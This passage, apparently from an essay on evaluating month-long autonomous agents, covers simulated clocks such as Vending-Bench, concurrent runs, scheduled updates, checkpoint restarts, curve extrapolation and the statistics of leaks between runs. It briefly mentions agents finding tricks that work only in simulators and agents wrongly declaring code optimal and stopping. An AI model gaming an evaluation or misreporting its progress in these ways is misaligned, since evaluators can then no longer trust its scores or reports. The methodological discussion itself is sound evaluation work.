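One way to limit these changes is to simulate the month. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* describes tests by Andon Labs, a research company, that can cover days, weeks or whole simulated years. In the company's Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The simulated clock moves forward as the agent acts, and the agent can skip from the end of one day to the next morning, so a simulated month doesn't take a real month.

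The evaluators control every supplier and customer, so each run can start with the same ones and a certificate won't expire halfway through. The main benefit is that a simulator could skip the 23 days that Prakash's stock agent spends waiting for an approval and a delivery. The shorter run would also need fewer checkpoints. The simulator can't shorten the agent's own work or a program that needs three days to run.

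Simulated time biases the result toward whatever the simulator includes. Simulated suppliers may be easier to predict than real ones, and an agent can discover tricks that work only on them. An agent can also spend an hour considering a price and lose nothing if the simulated clock stops, whereas a real shop would keep serving customers. The simulator should therefore advance its clock for each response or token. Project Vend tested a similar business in a real office, which covers more of what can go wrong but gives up most of the control.

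### Running everything in the same weeks

If evaluators want to compare two models on real services, they can run both at the same time. Suppose a change in the outside world adds $d_A$ points to model A's score and $d_B$ points to model B's. The measured difference is

$$(a + d_A) - (b + d_B) = (a-b) + (d_A-d_B),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the scores without the change. If the change affects both models equally, it cancels. If it doesn't, some bias remains. For example, a new web page with a useful hint helps only the model that searches for it.

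Running everything at the same time keeps the comparison fair, but the scores still apply only to those weeks. It also requires enough machines for all the runs at once, and runs that share a service are more likely to interfere with each other. Running one at a time would avoid that, but ten month-long runs would take ten months, and the last might face a very different web from the first. If a team can't run everything together, it should at least start each pair of runs on the same day and alternate which model gets which machine.

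### Updates on fixed dates

Evaluators can also declare in advance when changes will happen. For instance, they might install security updates and renew certificates after 240 and 480 working hours, and change nothing else. They can't hash updates that don't exist yet, but they can write the rule into the start manifest and record each update's digest when they install it. The run then has a sequence of declared states instead of an unknown series of small changes.

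Two runs that start a month apart will receive different updates at hour 240. If they start together, they can receive the same ones, but one agent may have finished the relevant work by then, while the other has a program running that the update breaks. Evaluators can reduce the damage by testing each update on a copy of the sandbox first. They should apply the same rule to every run, even if an update seems to disadvantage one agent. This method doesn't help with a hosted model or a public website, because their owners choose the dates.

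### Shorter runs from saved midpoints

Evaluators can also start new runs from a checkpoint, such as ten 24-hour runs from one saved at hour 480, to measure how well agents continue a large project. At $36 an hour, the ten runs cost about $8,600, a third of the price of one full run, and they all finish in a day. Each run needs new random seeds, its own credentials and a private copy of any service that the original run had changed.

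The result depends on which model produced the midpoint and how evaluators chose it. If a Claude model did the first 480 hours, another Claude model may follow its notes and code more easily than a GPT model would. If evaluators choose a midpoint because the run was going well, they leave out the agents that had already gone wrong by then. Starting from several midpoints, made by different models and chosen by a rule set in advance, reduces both biases. All ten runs from one midpoint also inherit its mistakes, so they show how much results vary after that point, not how much they would vary among runs started from the beginning.

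Short runs can't show directly how an agent copes with its own mistakes over a month. The evidence on whether long sessions help is mixed. In *EdgeBench*, agents that continued without interruption did better than agents that restarted independently. But *Stateless Language Agents* cites a comparison of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens in which long sessions eventually fell behind, so several shorter ones could use the same budget better. In that paper's own test with code for graphics cards, agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and stopped working, even after restarts that resumed their old sessions. In *Science Prediction Universe*, spending more time did not detectably improve accuracy. Evaluators should try a few runs of different lengths before paying for a month.

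They might also try to predict the long result from a short one. *EdgeBench* found that average scores over many tasks closely follow

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^\beta},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest score the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half of that, and $\beta$ controls how steeply it rises. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores up to 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point.

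That forecast extends to less than twice the observed time, whereas a forecast from 12 hours to 720 covers a factor of 60. For example, curves with ceilings of 60 and 100 points can both pass through 37 points at 6.5 hours and 45 at 12 hours, but reach 60 and 88 points at 720 hours. The formula also describes averages over many tasks. On a single task, scores may stay flat for hours and then jump, so a month-long project could easily depart from the curve.

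### Why one leak matters more

With five independent runs and a 50% success rate, the standard error is 22 percentage points. If the evaluators discard one run because of a leak, it rises to 25 points. If the first run left notes that all the others could read, only that first run is clean. A leak that turns one failure into a success raises the score by 20 points when there are five runs, but by only 0.2 points when there are 500.

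Repeating the affected run costs about another $25,500 at the estimate above, and the website or model may have changed by the time it starts. The evaluators then have to choose whether to use only the four runs from the same weeks or include a fifth from a later month.

Five scores are also too few to reveal most leaks, so evaluators have to rely on testing the seal beforehand. The model fees for five runs come to about $127,000, so a $1,000 set of marker tests saves money on average if it lowers the chance of spoiling the whole batch by more than 0.8 percentage points. The tests should include a checkpoint, a restore and a move to another machine, because a month-long run will probably need all three.

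Scoring the work at intervals also limits the loss. *EdgeBench*'s harness scores saved copies of the agent's work throughout a run without showing the agent the results. If evaluators discover that a leak reached one run on day 20, they still have its scores from the first 19 days and can compare all five runs up to that point. The scores within a run don't count as extra runs, because each depends on the work before it.

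Teams often have a good reason to carry work from one long attempt into the next. According to Anthropic, earlier failed attempts at the Fermat proof supplied about 7% of the final version's lines, not counting generated boilerplate. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* puts that total at about 10.5 million lines, so the failed attempts contributed roughly 700,000. Reusing them doesn't weaken the proof, which a computer has checked. Anyone who uses the 11 days to estimate how quickly agents can finish such a project should still count those lines as part of the starting state, because a team without them might have needed longer.
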